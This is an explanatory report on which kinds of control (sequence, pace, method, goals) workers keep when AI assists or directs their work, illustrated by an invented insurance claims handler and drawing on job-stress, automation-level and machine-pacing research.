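# Which kinds of control people need when AI assists or directs their work

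## Four kinds of control over work, and what they are meant to protect

Control over work is the say people have in their own jobs, and researchers usually call it job autonomy. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it for half a century, mostly for its links with motivation, performance and health. At first they treated it as a single quantity, the amount of freedom and independence a job gives the person doing it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Unknown about Job Autonomy* (Mücke, 2024) describes how later researchers split it into parts, such as choosing one's methods and scheduling one's own work. The paper also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, in which employees reported more autonomy on average than employees did in 1975.

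AI software can draft a decision, carry out a long series of steps or tell a person what to do next, and each of these can shift some control from the person to the software. Employers and regulators usually still expect someone to catch the AI's mistakes, which a person who has lost control of the work may be unable to do. Control also affects what the job is like for the person doing it. The general term "human control" is too imprecise for either concern, because a worker can keep one kind of control while losing another. This section therefore distinguishes between control over the sequence, pace, method and goals of the work.

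### A claims handler, and two ways to give them AI

In an invented example, a claims handler at a home insurance company must decide whether to pay a customer for a kitchen floor ruined by water, and how much. The policy covers burst pipes but excludes slow leaks. The file holds photographs, a plumber's report, a repair invoice and two irritated emails.

In the first design, the handler has a copilot, a language-model assistant built into the ordinary claims software. The handler picks a claim from the list, reads as much of the file as seems necessary, and decides whether and when to ask for a draft decision. The draft comes with reasons, and the handler can send it, rewrite it or throw it away.

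In the second design, the software automatically opens the next claim and starts an eleven-minute timer. Six steps appear in a fixed order, beginning with the AI's proposed decision, and each one unlocks only after the handler has ticked off the one before. A counter shows progress towards the day's target of 38 closed claims, and a score drops whenever a customer reopens one. The handler can still reject the AI's proposal by pressing a button.

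The copilot is AI that assists, which means it offers drafts, advice or analysis that the worker may use or ignore. The second design is AI that directs, which means it tells the worker what to do next, how, how fast or to what standard. The same language model could be used in both, so workers could not tell from the model's capabilities which of the two jobs they were about to get.

Much of the second design is algorithmic management, the use of software for managers' functions such as hiring, firing, coordinating work and monitoring performance. Mücke describes how it spread from gig-work platforms, where it handled all of those functions, to ordinary workplaces, which now use it for task allocation, scheduling and performance ratings. The possible risks to autonomy include workers having less say in how they work when algorithms give them instructions, and "working for data", the habit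 of favouring whatever the system counts, which constant measurement can encourage. For AI that assists, Mücke cites a milder forecast that employees will largely accept it as decision support. Mücke draws all of this from other researchers. The dissertation's own three studies concern autonomy and leadership, and none tests an AI system.

Assisting and directing can be hard to tell apart. A system might direct only the order of the work, choosing the next claim and leaving everything else to the handler. Or a manager might require a written justification for every rejected draft but none for an accepted one. By the end of a busy week, handlers would not feel free to reject drafts, even though the rules allowed it.

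Suppose the handler tells an agent, a language-model system that carries out many steps on its own towards a goal someone has given it, to clear the backlog of small water claims under the usual rules. The agent chooses the order and the method, but nobody is directing the handler. So for each kind of control, it helps to ask whether the work at stake is the person's own or the AI's. Being unable to choose how to spend the morning is a different problem for the handler from being unable to tell or influence how the agent reached four hundred decisions.

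### Telling the four apart

The way to separate the four kinds is to change one thing about the job and hold the rest still.

Control over sequence is a say in which task or step comes next, and in whether the person or the AI goes first. The test is whether the handler could do the same steps on the same claims in a different order. Under the second design they can't, because the software fixes both the order of the claims and the order of the steps within each claim. Who goes first matters because a handler who reads the plumber's report before the AI's proposal already has their own view when they see the proposal, while a handler who sees the proposal first reads the report knowing how the AI interpreted it.

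Control over pace is a say in how fast work arrives and how long each item may take. A handler with this control could, for example, give a claim twice the usual time without having to answer for it, or rush through sixty easy claims on a Friday to keep Monday free. A handler who sits idle between claims because the system releases them at fixed intervals has no control over pace, even though the work is slow.

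Control over method is control over how to do the task: the procedure, the tools and the judgements along the way. The handler has it if they could decide the same claim in the same time and to the same standard by another route, such as telephoning the plumber. If the six steps do not include a phone call and the software will not accept one in place of a step, the handler has lost control over method at that point.

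Control over goals means having a say in what the work is for, what counts as done and how people judge it. The handler has this control if they can change what counts as handling this claim well. They might argue that a refusal the customer overturns a month later should not have counted as a closed claim.

Real designs tend to remove several kinds of control at once, and the tests still work on them. The six-step checklist removes control over both sequence and method. If handlers could do the steps in any order, they would regain control over sequence but still have no say in what the steps are. The daily target of 38 claims is harder to classify because it affects both pace and goals. At eleven minutes each, 38 claims take just under seven hours, which leaves little slack in a working day. The target also defines what counts as doing the job well. An employer could change that definition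 by judging handlers on accuracy, even if claims still arrived every eleven minutes, or could relax the pace by counting closed claims once a month without setting a daily target.

Override is the power to reject, change or stop what the AI proposes or does. It is not one of the four kinds of control. The second design provides it through that button but takes away all other control. Some AI laws require this kind of power, but a person may have it without being able to use it well.

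### What the existing questionnaires cover

No standard questionnaire follows this four-way division, but three existing ones cover much of it. Breaugh (1999), in *Further investigation of the work autonomy scales*, returned to a 1985 instrument that measures three facets of autonomy: the choice of procedure (method autonomy), the choice of when to do which activity (scheduling autonomy), and the power to change one's objectives or to shift which parts of the job weigh most in an evaluation (criteria autonomy). None of the items is about speed. Breaugh also wanted to separate autonomy from working independently of other people, which older measures had mixed up with it. A lighthouse keeper, for example, works alone but has to follow a strict timetable.

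Jackson, Wall and colleagues (1993), in *New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, divided control differently, into timing control and method control. They developed a scale for each, along with scales for monitoring demand, problem-solving demand and responsibility for production. A confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers cluster the way a theory predicts, found that the same five-part model fitted two samples of shop-floor employees. Scores also differed between employees in different jobs and between those working with contrasting technologies. Together, these results are decent evidence that timing and method are separate kinds of control on a factory floor. They don't show whether sequence and pace are separate, because the timing scale combines deciding the order of one's tasks with setting one's own pace. The method scale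 also combines different kinds of control. In addition to the choice of methods, it covers control over the quantity and quality of what one produces, which are closer to pace and goals.

The third instrument is the Work Design Questionnaire, which Morgeson and Humphrey published in 2006. Mücke takes from it a definition of autonomy as discretion over daily work decisions, work methods and work scheduling. The questionnaire's scheduling items cover the order of work but not its speed. Its decision-making items concern initiative and judgement in general, without mentioning who sets the objectives.

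| Instrument | Sequence | Pace | Method | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaugh's scales | Scheduling autonomy | Gap | Method autonomy | Criteria autonomy |
| Jackson and colleagues' scales | Timing control | Timing control (same scale) | Method control | Gap, apart from an item on quality |
| Work Design Questionnaire | Scheduling autonomy | Gap | Methods autonomy | Gap; decision-making autonomy comes nearest |
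| Whether the person or the AI goes first | Gap in all three | – | – | – |

No instrument measures sequence and pace on separate scales, so this literature can't be the basis for separating them. The reason to separate them is that software can control one without the other. For example, a system can set the order of claims without timing the handler, or time the handler on claims they chose themselves. Whether the two also affect people differently is an empirical question.

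Answers to questions like these need careful interpretation. GESIS, a German social-science institute, pretested a survey item on whether people can choose or change their methods of work. About 90% of the German respondents said they could, against roughly 70% in the UK and in Poland, but respondents in the three countries seem to have understood "methods of work" somewhat differently. Among those who answered no, about 65% in each country pointed to procedures or guidelines. One Polish respondent explained that the procedures were clearly defined "and the system parameterized", which could also describe the claims handler's six steps. But a self-employed respondent in the UK also answered no, saying there was only one way to translate a document, a limit that no manager or machine had imposed.

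Workers describe their own jobs in these questionnaires, so the answers measure how much control people believe they have. That belief may be much of what matters for wellbeing, but it is a poor guide to oversight, because a handler can feel fully in charge while approving everything the AI proposes.

Survey data on AI cover one small part of control over goals, which is whether people assess the quality of their own work. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found in its 2024 survey that people who use generative AI are more likely to do so, particularly professionals and managers. Users also report less monotonous work. The finding on self-assessment fits the idea that AI that assists leaves workers in control of standards. It fits equally well with the explanation that people who already judged their own work were the first to take up the tools. The survey also took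 place before agents had become common.

### Levels of automation, and what they leave out

Engineers approached the division of work between people and machines differently. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in tasks such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. It introduced a ten-level scale that human-factors researchers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level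 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

A single scale of automation can't describe a machine that gathers nearly all the information but makes none of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The paper also points out that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

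For the claims handler, the two designs differ by only one level of decision automation under this scheme. In both, the software gathers the file, so acquisition is highly automated. The AI also analyses the file in both, though the copilot does so only when the handler asks. For the decision, the copilot offers a single suggestion (level 4), while the directing system offers a single suggestion and executes it on approval (level 5). Yet the handler with the copilot runs their own day, while the handler under the directing system has a timer, a checklist and a quota.

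A defender of the scheme could reply that choosing the next claim is also a decision, which an analyst should score separately. That is fair, and it lets the scheme cover control over sequence and, with some stretching, the timer. But both schemes still describe who decides and who acts on a task whose purpose is already settled. Time appears explicitly in the ten-level scale only at level 6, where the machine limits how long the person has to veto an action. Goals hardly appear at all. This suited underwater work, where the operator knew what to recover before the vehicle left the ship, but it suits an office less well when software also sets the target.

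Human-factors researchers also have doubts about these models. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the mismatch between prediction and real life is frustrating. They also agree that the results of people working with automation probably depend on more than how people process information. The levels are still useful for describing what a machine does, but they are a weak basis for predicting how well the person working with it will cope.

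### What control is supposed to protect

Oversight is a person's practical ability to notice that an AI is wrong, understand why, and correct or stop it in time. Suppose the AI proposes to refuse the kitchen-floor claim as a slow leak. The first page of the plumber's report mentions corrosion, but the second describes a joint that gave way overnight. The handler will notice the problem only if they have read the second page or have some other reason to doubt the proposal. They then have to work out that the AI based the refusal on the word "corrosion", and decide whether a corroded joint that fails overnight is a burst pipe. That decision takes knowledge of the policy and the authority to apply it. The handler also has to enter the correction before the refusal letter goes out.

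Any one of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A handler with forty seconds left on the timer may notice the second page and still let the refusal go through. Different kinds of control may protect different steps. Noticing may suffer when the AI goes first or time runs short, understanding when somebody else prescribes the method, and deciding when the handler doesn't know what the decision is supposed to achieve. These pairings are guesses, but researchers can test them by planting errors in an AI's output and counting how many errors people catch. They also need to count false alarms, because a handler who rejected every proposal would catch every error but would be useless as an overseer.

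Wellbeing needs more than one measure because it covers strain, exhaustion, depressive symptoms, job satisfaction, motivation and work-related disease, which can change independently. The handler in the second design might finish each day less tired, because the software has removed many small choices, but care less about the work after a few months. These effects also take different amounts of time to appear. A survey can detect a change in job satisfaction within weeks, but heart disease takes years to develop, so a short trial of a new AI tool cannot show much about whether the tool raises or lowers the risk.

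People usually expect more control to be better for workers, and a long research tradition, including Karasek's model of job strain, supports that view. Mücke accepts that substantial theory and evidence link autonomy with motivation, health and wellbeing, but also points to a small and growing set of studies in which granting autonomy did not help, and argues that researchers still do not know when or why this happens. Making decisions takes effort, and so does watching a machine, which is roughly what the monitoring-demand scale of Jackson and colleagues measures. If the insurer made its handlers write down their own verdict on every claim before seeing the AI's, they might well catch more bad refusals, but they might also go home more tired.

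## What job-stress research has found about control

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to find out which features of a job make people exhausted, depressed or physically ill. Much of this work tests the demand-control model, which Robert Karasek introduced in 1979. In the model, demands are how much work people have and how fast they must do it. Control, which Karasek called decision latitude, combines decision authority (a say in decisions) with skill discretion (using and developing skills). Hardly any of the studies concern AI, but the largest have followed more than a million workers for about a decade, which is longer than any language-model assistant has existed.

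### Four types of job

Jobs can be divided into four types by whether demands and control are high or low. The claims handler who works through six fixed steps against an eleven-minute timer has a high-strain job, with high demands and low control. If the insurer kept the fixed steps but sent only a dozen claims a day, the job would be passive, with low demands and low control. The handler with the copilot has a low-strain job in a quiet month, with low demands and high control. In the week after a storm, the same handler has an active job, because demands rise while control stays high.

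Karasek expected the worst health in high-strain jobs and the best in low-strain jobs, with active and passive jobs in between. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* that Karasek still thought active jobs were the most desirable, because people in undemanding jobs don't become more competent.

In the model, control has two separate effects. It adds to wellbeing whatever the demands are, and it buffers demands, so that a heavy workload does less damage to people who can decide how to deal with it. If control has only the first effect, a handler with a dozen claims a day gains as much from it as a handler with 38. If it also buffers demands, the insurer should give control first to the handlers under the most pressure.

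The evidence that job demands and control have separate effects is better than the evidence that control buffers the effect of demands. Konze, Rivkin and Schmidt (2017), in *Is Job Control a Double-Edged Sword?*, cite three meta-analyses that support separate effects, though mostly from surveys taken at a single point in time. They report that only 30–48% of the studies in earlier meta-analyses supported buffering.

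### Is the combination worse than the sum of its parts?

Burr, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand–Control Model as a Predictor of Depressive Symptoms*, tested for buffering among 2,212 German employees, who described their jobs in 2011 or 2012. About five years later, they answered nine questions about depressive symptoms, and anyone who scored at least 10 out of 27 counted as having them. The rate ratios below compare each type of job with the low-strain type, adjusted for initial symptoms, age, gender and socioeconomic position.

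| Type of job | Demands | Control | Had depressive symptoms at follow-up | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-strain | Low | High | 6% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Passive | Low | Low | 11% | 1.42 (0.96–2.10) |
| Active | High | High | 9% | 1.31 (0.87–1.96) |
| High-strain | High | Low | 14% | 1.51 (1.03–2.23) |

To see whether the combination carries a surplus, the researchers calculated the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI. A rate ratio of 1 means no extra risk, so the extra risk is 0.42 for low control alone, 0.31 for high demands alone and 0.51 for both together. RERI is the third number minus the other two, which comes to the same thing as:

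RERI = 1.51 − 1.42 − 1.31 + 1 = −0.22

If control buffered the effect of high demands, the number would be positive, because low control would make high demands more harmful. The paper's table gives −0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.43, and its abstract gives −0.26. None of these estimates differs clearly from zero. The unadjusted percentages also show no sign of buffering. Low control adds five points to the 6% in low-strain jobs and high demands add three, for a total of 14%, which is the same as the figure for high-strain jobs.

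This is weak evidence that no surplus exists. The interval stretches up to 0.43, about as large as the whole effect of low control, and the researchers calculated that the study had only a 53% chance of detecting a risk that was 50% higher. Burr and colleagues list three larger, earlier studies, from Belgium, Finland and France, and a meta-analysis of 120,211 workers. None found an interaction for depression or related outcomes. But those studies tested whether the combined risk exceeded the product of the separate risks, which takes a higher combined risk than exceeding their sum. With the German figures, the product is 1.86 and the sum is 1.73.

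Research on people who leave work because of ill health gives a similar picture. Knardahl, Johannessen and colleagues (2017), in *The contribution from psychological, social, and organizational work factors*, pooled studies of disability retirement, nearly all of them Nordic. People with low control had 1.40 times the risk of disability retirement of those with more control (interval 1.21–1.61). For low control combined with high demands, the figure was hardly higher, at 1.45, and the interval (0.96–2.19) included no effect. The combination may matter more when the work is physically heavy. Badarin, Hemmingsson and colleagues (2023), in *Combined exposure to heavy physical workload and low job control*, followed 1.8 million Swedish workers and found more disability pensions among people with both burdens than the sum of the separate risks would predict. This excess was no longer statistically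 significant after adjustment for education, past unemployment and other differences.

If the effects of job demands and control simply add, control helps even in an undemanding job, but it can't make an excessive workload harmless. Giving more say over the work to the handler who has to process 38 claims a day should lower their risk, though the risk from the quota itself would remain.

### Heart disease

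The IPD-Work consortium, which pools individual records from European cohort studies, published its best-known estimate in 2012. It attributed 3.4% of coronary heart disease cases to job strain, the combination of high demands and low control. That is the share of cases that would not occur if nobody had a high-strain job, assuming that job strain causes the disease.

Researchers still disagree about that condition. In July 2026, Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues pooled 21 studies in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* and estimated a relative risk of 1.14 (1.06–1.23) for job strain. The relative risk was 1.10 (1.03–1.18) for low control alone and 1.03 (0.96–1.11) for high demands alone, so control seems to matter more than workload here. The effects are small in absolute terms. In one large Danish study, employees developed coronary heart disease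 at a rate of 15 cases per 10,000 people a year, and a 14% increase would be about two extra cases.

Bonde and colleagues call the evidence for a causal link limited, partly because the result depends on who describes the job. The estimate was 1.18 in studies that asked workers about their own jobs and 1.06 (0.99–1.13) in studies that used a job-exposure matrix, which gives everyone in an occupation the same average score. A matrix keeps a worker's mood or early symptoms from affecting the score, but it also hides differences between people in the same occupation. The handler with the copilot and the handler with the timer would receive identical scores.

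Lavigne-Robichaud, Landsbergis and colleagues (2026) make that second point in their reply, *Job strain and ischemic heart disease*, published two months later. They argue that 1.14 is too low because crude scores obscure real differences, some studies adjust for conditions such as high blood pressure through which strain might cause harm, and people made ill by their jobs leave the workforce before they are counted. They also point out that excluding heart disease diagnosed early in a study does not weaken the link, which it should if people with undiagnosed disease were exaggerating the strain of their jobs. A later cohort study with the same lead author attributed 18.2% of new cases to job strain.

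The Danish study, *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, raises a different difficulty, which is whether strain damages the heart directly. It covered 1.66 million employees and used a matrix, and people in high-strain occupations had a risk 1.10 times as high (1.07–1.13). But in the analysis of year-to-year changes, the figure was 1.20 both for people who had just left job strain and for people who had just entered it, and only 1.07 for people who stayed in it. If strain did the damage directly, staying in it should be worse than leaving. Perhaps people leave demanding occupations because they are already unwell, or perhaps changing occupation is itself a strain. A small effect of low control on the heart is still plausible, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing one AI design over another.

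### Taking control apart

All these estimates treat control as one quantity, but Burr and colleagues also looked at its two components separately. Employees with low decision authority were 1.30 times as likely to have depressive symptoms five years later (1.01–1.66), and those with low skill discretion were 1.18 times as likely (0.93–1.51). The two estimates did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.58), and their intervals overlap almost entirely. The results therefore don't show that only authority matters, even though only its interval excludes 1. In a second analysis, which divided the scales at different points, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04).

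The Whitehall II study of 10,308 London civil servants also suggests that decision authority matters more for mental health than skill discretion. In the figures Burr and colleagues quote, men with low decision authority had 1.29 times the risk of common mental disorders (confidence interval 1.1–1.5), and women had 1.37 times the risk (1.1–1.8). The intervals for low skill discretion were 0.9–1.3 for men and 0.8–1.4 for women. A smaller study in Stockholm could not distinguish the effects of the two. Having a say probably protects mental health somewhat better than having interesting work, but nobody has shown this firmly.

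The research is less clear about what people need a say in, because studies define "decision authority" differently. The German questions covered people's influence over their work in general, what they do, how much work they get and whom they work with. Karasek's own questionnaire also covers freedom to decide how to do the work. Badarin and colleagues built their Swedish score from questions about when to do tasks, the pace of work, breaks and the structure of the work. Order and speed therefore make up most of the Swedish score, but none of the German questions specifically covers them.

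Finne, Christensen and Knardahl (2014), in *Psychological and Social Work Factors as Predictors of Mental Distress*, used narrower scales. They surveyed employees of 48 Norwegian organisations twice, two years apart, and left out those who already had marked symptoms of anxiety or depression at the start. Among the remaining 3,212 employees, 219 had developed such symptoms by the second survey. The decision control scale covered influence over tasks, choice of co-workers and contact with clients, while the scale for control over work intensity covered time, pace and breaks.

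Control over work intensity did not predict later distress, with an odds ratio of 0.90 (99% interval 0.71–1.14), where a figure below 1 means lower odds of distress. The odds ratio for decision control was lower, at 0.75, but its interval (0.56–1.02) also narrowly included 1, which means no effect. When the researchers averaged each person's answers from the two surveys, decision control was clearly protective, at 0.58 (0.39–0.86), while the effect of control over intensity remained uncertain, at 0.85 (0.67–1.07). The averaged figures need some caution because half of each average comes from the same day as the symptoms, and people who feel low may rate their jobs more harshly.

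This is the best evidence that a say over tasks does more for mental health than a say over pace, but only one of the 3,644 people who answered both surveys was a plant or machine operator. Most of the others were professionals, technicians and managers, and machines rarely set the pace of their work. A larger follow-up study, *Psychological and Social Work Factors as Predictors of Mental Distress and Positive Affect* (Finne, Christensen and Knardahl, 2016), again linked decision control to less distress, and also to more enjoyment and hope, but it left out control over intensity. Once the researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start, the link held for individuals but not for whole departments. That could mean that jobs differ within a department, or that cheerful people describe their jobs more favorably.

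The British household survey Understanding Society is the survey closest to the four kinds of control. It asks employees separately how much influence they have over their tasks, their pace of work, how they do their work, the order of their tasks and their working hours. *Autonomy in Paid Work and Employee Subjective Well-being* (Wheatley, 2017) used two rounds of the survey. The table shows how having "a lot" of each kind of influence, compared with none, is associated with job satisfaction. Larger numbers mean more satisfaction, and the model estimates all five together.

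| "A lot" of influence over | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Job tasks | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| Pace of work | 0.186 | 0.152 |
| Manner of work | 0.031 (not significant) | 0.115 |
| Order of tasks | −0.066 (weak evidence) | −0.049 (not significant) |
| Working hours | 0.021 (not significant) | 0.095 |

Influence over tasks had the strongest link. It doesn't exactly match any of the four kinds, but having a say in what the job consists of is closer to control over goals than control over order. Control over pace had the second strongest link and also predicted improvements in job satisfaction between the two rounds, slightly more reliably for men than for women. Control over order showed no benefit in any of Wheatley's models.

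The British and Norwegian studies measured different outcomes, so their results on pace don't necessarily conflict. Having a say over pace may well make people like their jobs more without protecting them from anxiety or depression. An employer would have to track mental health as well as job satisfaction to find out.

### Matching the control to the demand

Konze and colleagues suggest that broad scales hide the effects of control by mixing it with variety and learning. They cite a 1996 study by Wall and colleagues that measured only timing control and method control, the same two kinds that Jackson and colleagues distinguished on the shop floor. Control measured this way had the effects that the demand-control model predicts, but parallel analyses with a broader measure did not show them. The result supports measuring timing and method control instead of using a general score, but it doesn't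 show which of the two is responsible for the effects.

The matching principle makes a more precise prediction, that a resource helps most against the kind of demand it fits. Control over timing should therefore help most against time pressure. A handler who can move three difficult claims to tomorrow can ease a crowded afternoon, but that freedom doesn't help with a customer who shouts down the phone.

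Konze and colleagues surveyed 139 employees of an energy company twice, six months apart. Job control, which combined control over timing and method, weakened the effect of a heavy workload on emotional exhaustion. But it strengthened the effect of emotional dissonance, the strain of showing feelings one doesn't have, such as patience with a customer. The proposed explanation is that making choices and hiding feelings both take self-control, so people who must do both run short of it. The sample is small, but the result gives one reason why studies so often disagree about whether control protects people from job demands, since most of them combine different kinds of demands.

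A more direct test is *Under what conditions does job control moderate the relationship between time pressure* (2017), a two-wave study of 206 employees. It compared timing autonomy with autonomy over decisions and methods. As the matching principle predicts, timing autonomy most changed the effect of time pressure on work engagement, and only timing autonomy changed its effect on general wellbeing.

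The researchers had expected autonomy to help people who believe they control what happens to them. Instead, as time pressure rose, high autonomy harmed those people's engagement and wellbeing, and it improved the engagement of people who attribute events to luck or other people. This gives some support to the idea that timing control matters most under time pressure, but the study does not support the simpler claim that it helps everyone. An insurer that let all its handlers set their own schedules in a busy month should not expect all of them to feel better.

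### Instructions from software and from machines

DiWaBe, a 2019 German telephone survey of more than 8,000 employees at about 2,000 companies, asked how often technology gives people instructions, for example about the next work step. Niehaus and colleagues analysed the answers of 6,153 employees, which on average fell between "rarely" and "sometimes" for both software and machines. The survey predates today's language-model assistants, and most of the software it covered was not AI, but being told the next step by a program is much the same experience whether or not the program uses AI.

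The table shows how each working condition varied with the frequency of instructions. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Dashes mark results that were not statistically significant.

| What employees reported | Instructions from software | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Say over organising their work | −0.147 | −0.055 |
| Say over working speed | −0.101 | −0.090 |
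| Say over how to approach a task | −0.125 | −0.068 |
| Say over the amount of work | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Repetition of work steps | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Physical stress | 0.101 | – |
| Multitasking | −0.039 | – |
| Interruptions | – | 0.045 |
| Information overload | – | 0.131 |
| Physical exhaustion | – | 0.101 |
| Feeling drained | – | 0.071 |
| Emotional exhaustion | – | – |

People who received more instructions, whether from machines or software, had less of every kind of control the survey asked about. Their work was also more repetitive, which was the strongest link in both columns, though none of the links is large. Instructions from machines were linked to two of the survey's three indicators of burnout, shown in the last three rows, while instructions from software were linked to none.

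Loss of control can't explain that difference by itself. Software instructions went with a bigger loss of say over organising work and approaching tasks, but the workers who received them were no more exhausted. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with software have more control to begin with, so they still have enough after losing some. Information overload and interruptions could also explain the difference, since they rose only with instructions from machines. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers questioned people only once and didn't assign them to their jobs. They also left out anyone who had been off sick for 200 days or more in the past year, which may have excluded some of the people most exhausted by their work.

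The empty cells in the software column are not reassuring. They describe offices where a program prompted people occasionally, whereas the handler on the timer gets an instruction every couple of minutes, all day.

### Why surveys struggle to separate the kinds

Jobs that give people one kind of control usually give them the others too. In Wheatley's data, about 90% of managers had at least some influence over their tasks, pace, manner and order of work. Across all employees, the survey's items on control had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.828, a measure of how closely answers move together, with a maximum of 1. A score this high supports combining the items into a single measure of control, but it also suggests that the five kinds are hard to measure separately.

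Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 handlers, of whom 450 control both the order and the pace of their work and another 450 control neither. The researcher can distinguish the effects of order and pace only from the remaining 100, who control one but not the other. Those 100 may be unusual in other ways; for example, they might all work in the one office with the old software.

Statistical models don't solve this problem. Burr and colleagues, Finne and colleagues and the DiWaBe analysts put each feature into a separate model, so the estimate for one feature can include the effects of others that tend to occur with it. A say over speed might look protective only because people who have it also choose their methods. Wheatley put all the kinds of control into one model, but estimates of their separate effects are unstable when the kinds overlap heavily. The slightly negative figure for task order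 among men may reflect this instability more than any real dislike of choosing what to do next. Questions can also blur the kinds before any analysis begins, as when they mix up working fast, which is a demand, with having no say over the speed.

A better approach is to change the jobs and see what happens. Bond and Bunce (2001) did this in *Job control mediates change in a work reorganization intervention for stress reduction*, which studied a scheme in which employees helped to reorganise their own work so that they had more choice in it. A year later their mental health, sickness absence and self-rated performance had improved, and the rise in job control statistically accounted for the gains. This is stronger evidence that raising control helps than any survey of existing jobs, although the study was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment. But the scheme raised several kinds of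 control at once, and being asked how to improve their own work may help people even if nothing changes as a result. To separate the effects of each kind, researchers have to change one at a time, for example by altering only who schedules the tasks. Such experiments are easier when software directs the work, because a company can turn off one feature, such as a timer, and keep others, such as a checklist.

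### Can people have too much control?

Peter Warr's 1987 vitamin model predicts that too much job control damages mental health, as too little does, whereas most theories of job design assume that more autonomy is better. Warr compared the features of a job to vitamins, some of which are harmless in excess and others poisonous. Niehaus and colleagues explain that money and physical security belong to the harmless group, where the benefit levels off once people have enough. Job control belongs to the other group, along with variety and the use of skills. Warr did not say how much is too much, which makes the model hard to refute, because almost any result could be explained as falling below or above the optimal amount.

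Recent studies have found that autonomy has costs, but they have not identified a level at which its benefits peak. Mehmood, Hamstra and colleagues (2026), in *Job autonomy as a double-edged sword*, followed 331 employees over three waves. Those with more autonomy spent more time thinking over work problems, which improved their performance but also made it harder for them to detach from work when off duty. In this account, the cost comes from the same mechanism as the benefit, not from autonomy passing a particular level, so an employer who wants people to think hard about their work will probably get some of both. Mehmood and colleagues recommend helping people leave work problems at work, and they do not recommend cutting autonomy.

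How much control people want also matters. *Beyond the resource perspective* (2025) surveyed more than 700 German employees four times over two and a half years, asking how much autonomy they had and how much they wanted. People with more autonomy were more likely to see it as a help or a welcome challenge, especially when they had about as much as they wanted. They saw less benefit in it when the amount they had didn't match the amount they wanted. A new claims handler may be glad of a fixed list of steps for the first three months but resent the same list a year later.

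## Control over pace

Losing control over pace is different from working fast or having a deadline, though people easily confuse them because the three often occur together. People can work fast during an emergency operation and still control their pace, while workers on a production line can lack that control even when the line is slow.

A surgeon operating on a patient who is bleeding heavily has to work fast and can't extend the deadline, but still controls the pace within it. The surgeon can hurry through the first incision, slow down beside an artery and stop for a few seconds to look. A worker who puts lids on jars can lack this control even when idle most of the time. Suppose a jar arrives every forty seconds and each lid takes ten. Six jars then need only one minute of work every four minutes, but the worker can't pause the line, or do all six in a row and spend the other three minutes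 on the phone.

| | Works fast? | Has a deadline? | Has a say over speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in an emergency | Yes | Yes, because of the bleeding | Yes, within that limit |
| Worker on the slow line | No | A loose one for each jar | No |
| Claims handler on the eleven-minute timer | Usually | Yes, for every claim | No |
| Claims handler with the copilot and a report due on Friday | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

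The demand-control model counts working fast as a demand, and its measure of control covers decisions and skills in general. Its results, such as the weak link between demands and heart disease, therefore don't show whether having no say over speed does harm. To find out, researchers have to compare people who do the same work at the same speed, some of whom chose the pace and some of whom had it set for them.

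### Machine-paced work

Machine pacing means working at a rate that a machine sets and the worker would not have chosen. Hurrell and Colligan (1987), in *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork*, distinguished control over when a task starts from control over how long it lasts. The claims software takes away both, since it opens each claim and limits the time handlers spend on it. The insurer could instead let handlers open each claim when they are ready and then give them eleven minutes, or release claims at fixed intervals without limiting the time spent on each. Hurrell and Colligan noted that researchers had hardly studied such mixed arrangements, which software now makes easy to build.

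The best-known study of machine pacing, published by Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström in 1978, took place at a sawmill in northern Sweden. According to Hurrell and Colligan's summary, workers in paced jobs had higher levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two hormones that prepare the body for effort, than sawmill workers who set their own pace. The paced workers also said they felt more keyed up.

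In 1976, two members of the same research group, Frankenhaeuser and Gardell, had published a comparison of fourteen people in paced jobs with ten in maintenance and other less restricted work. The paced workers had more psychosomatic, cardiovascular and nervous complaints. The two papers may well describe the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The jobs also differed in many ways besides pacing. Someone who repairs machines moves around, talks to colleagues and does something different each hour. In the 1976 paper, workers with shorter work cycles had higher adrenaline, which points to repetition as much as to pacing.

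Hurrell and Colligan single out a 1981 interview study at a British car plant because Broadbent and Gath tried to separate repetitive work from paced work in it. Repetitive work was associated with job dissatisfaction but not anxiety, and paced work with anxiety but not dissatisfaction. A survey of job satisfaction alone would have missed the problem with pacing. The finding also helps explain the unclear result for control over work intensity in the Norwegian survey, where few people had machine-paced jobs.

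Sorting letters is more like deciding insurance claims than sawing timber is, because it consists of reading, recognising and choosing. In 1985 Hurrell compared more than two thousand operators of paced letter-sorting machines with postal workers whose jobs were not paced. Both male and female operators reported worse moods on all six scales. Like most of the field studies, this one compared people who already held different jobs, and Hurrell and Colligan warn that such comparisons often do not account for differences in age, pay and shift work.

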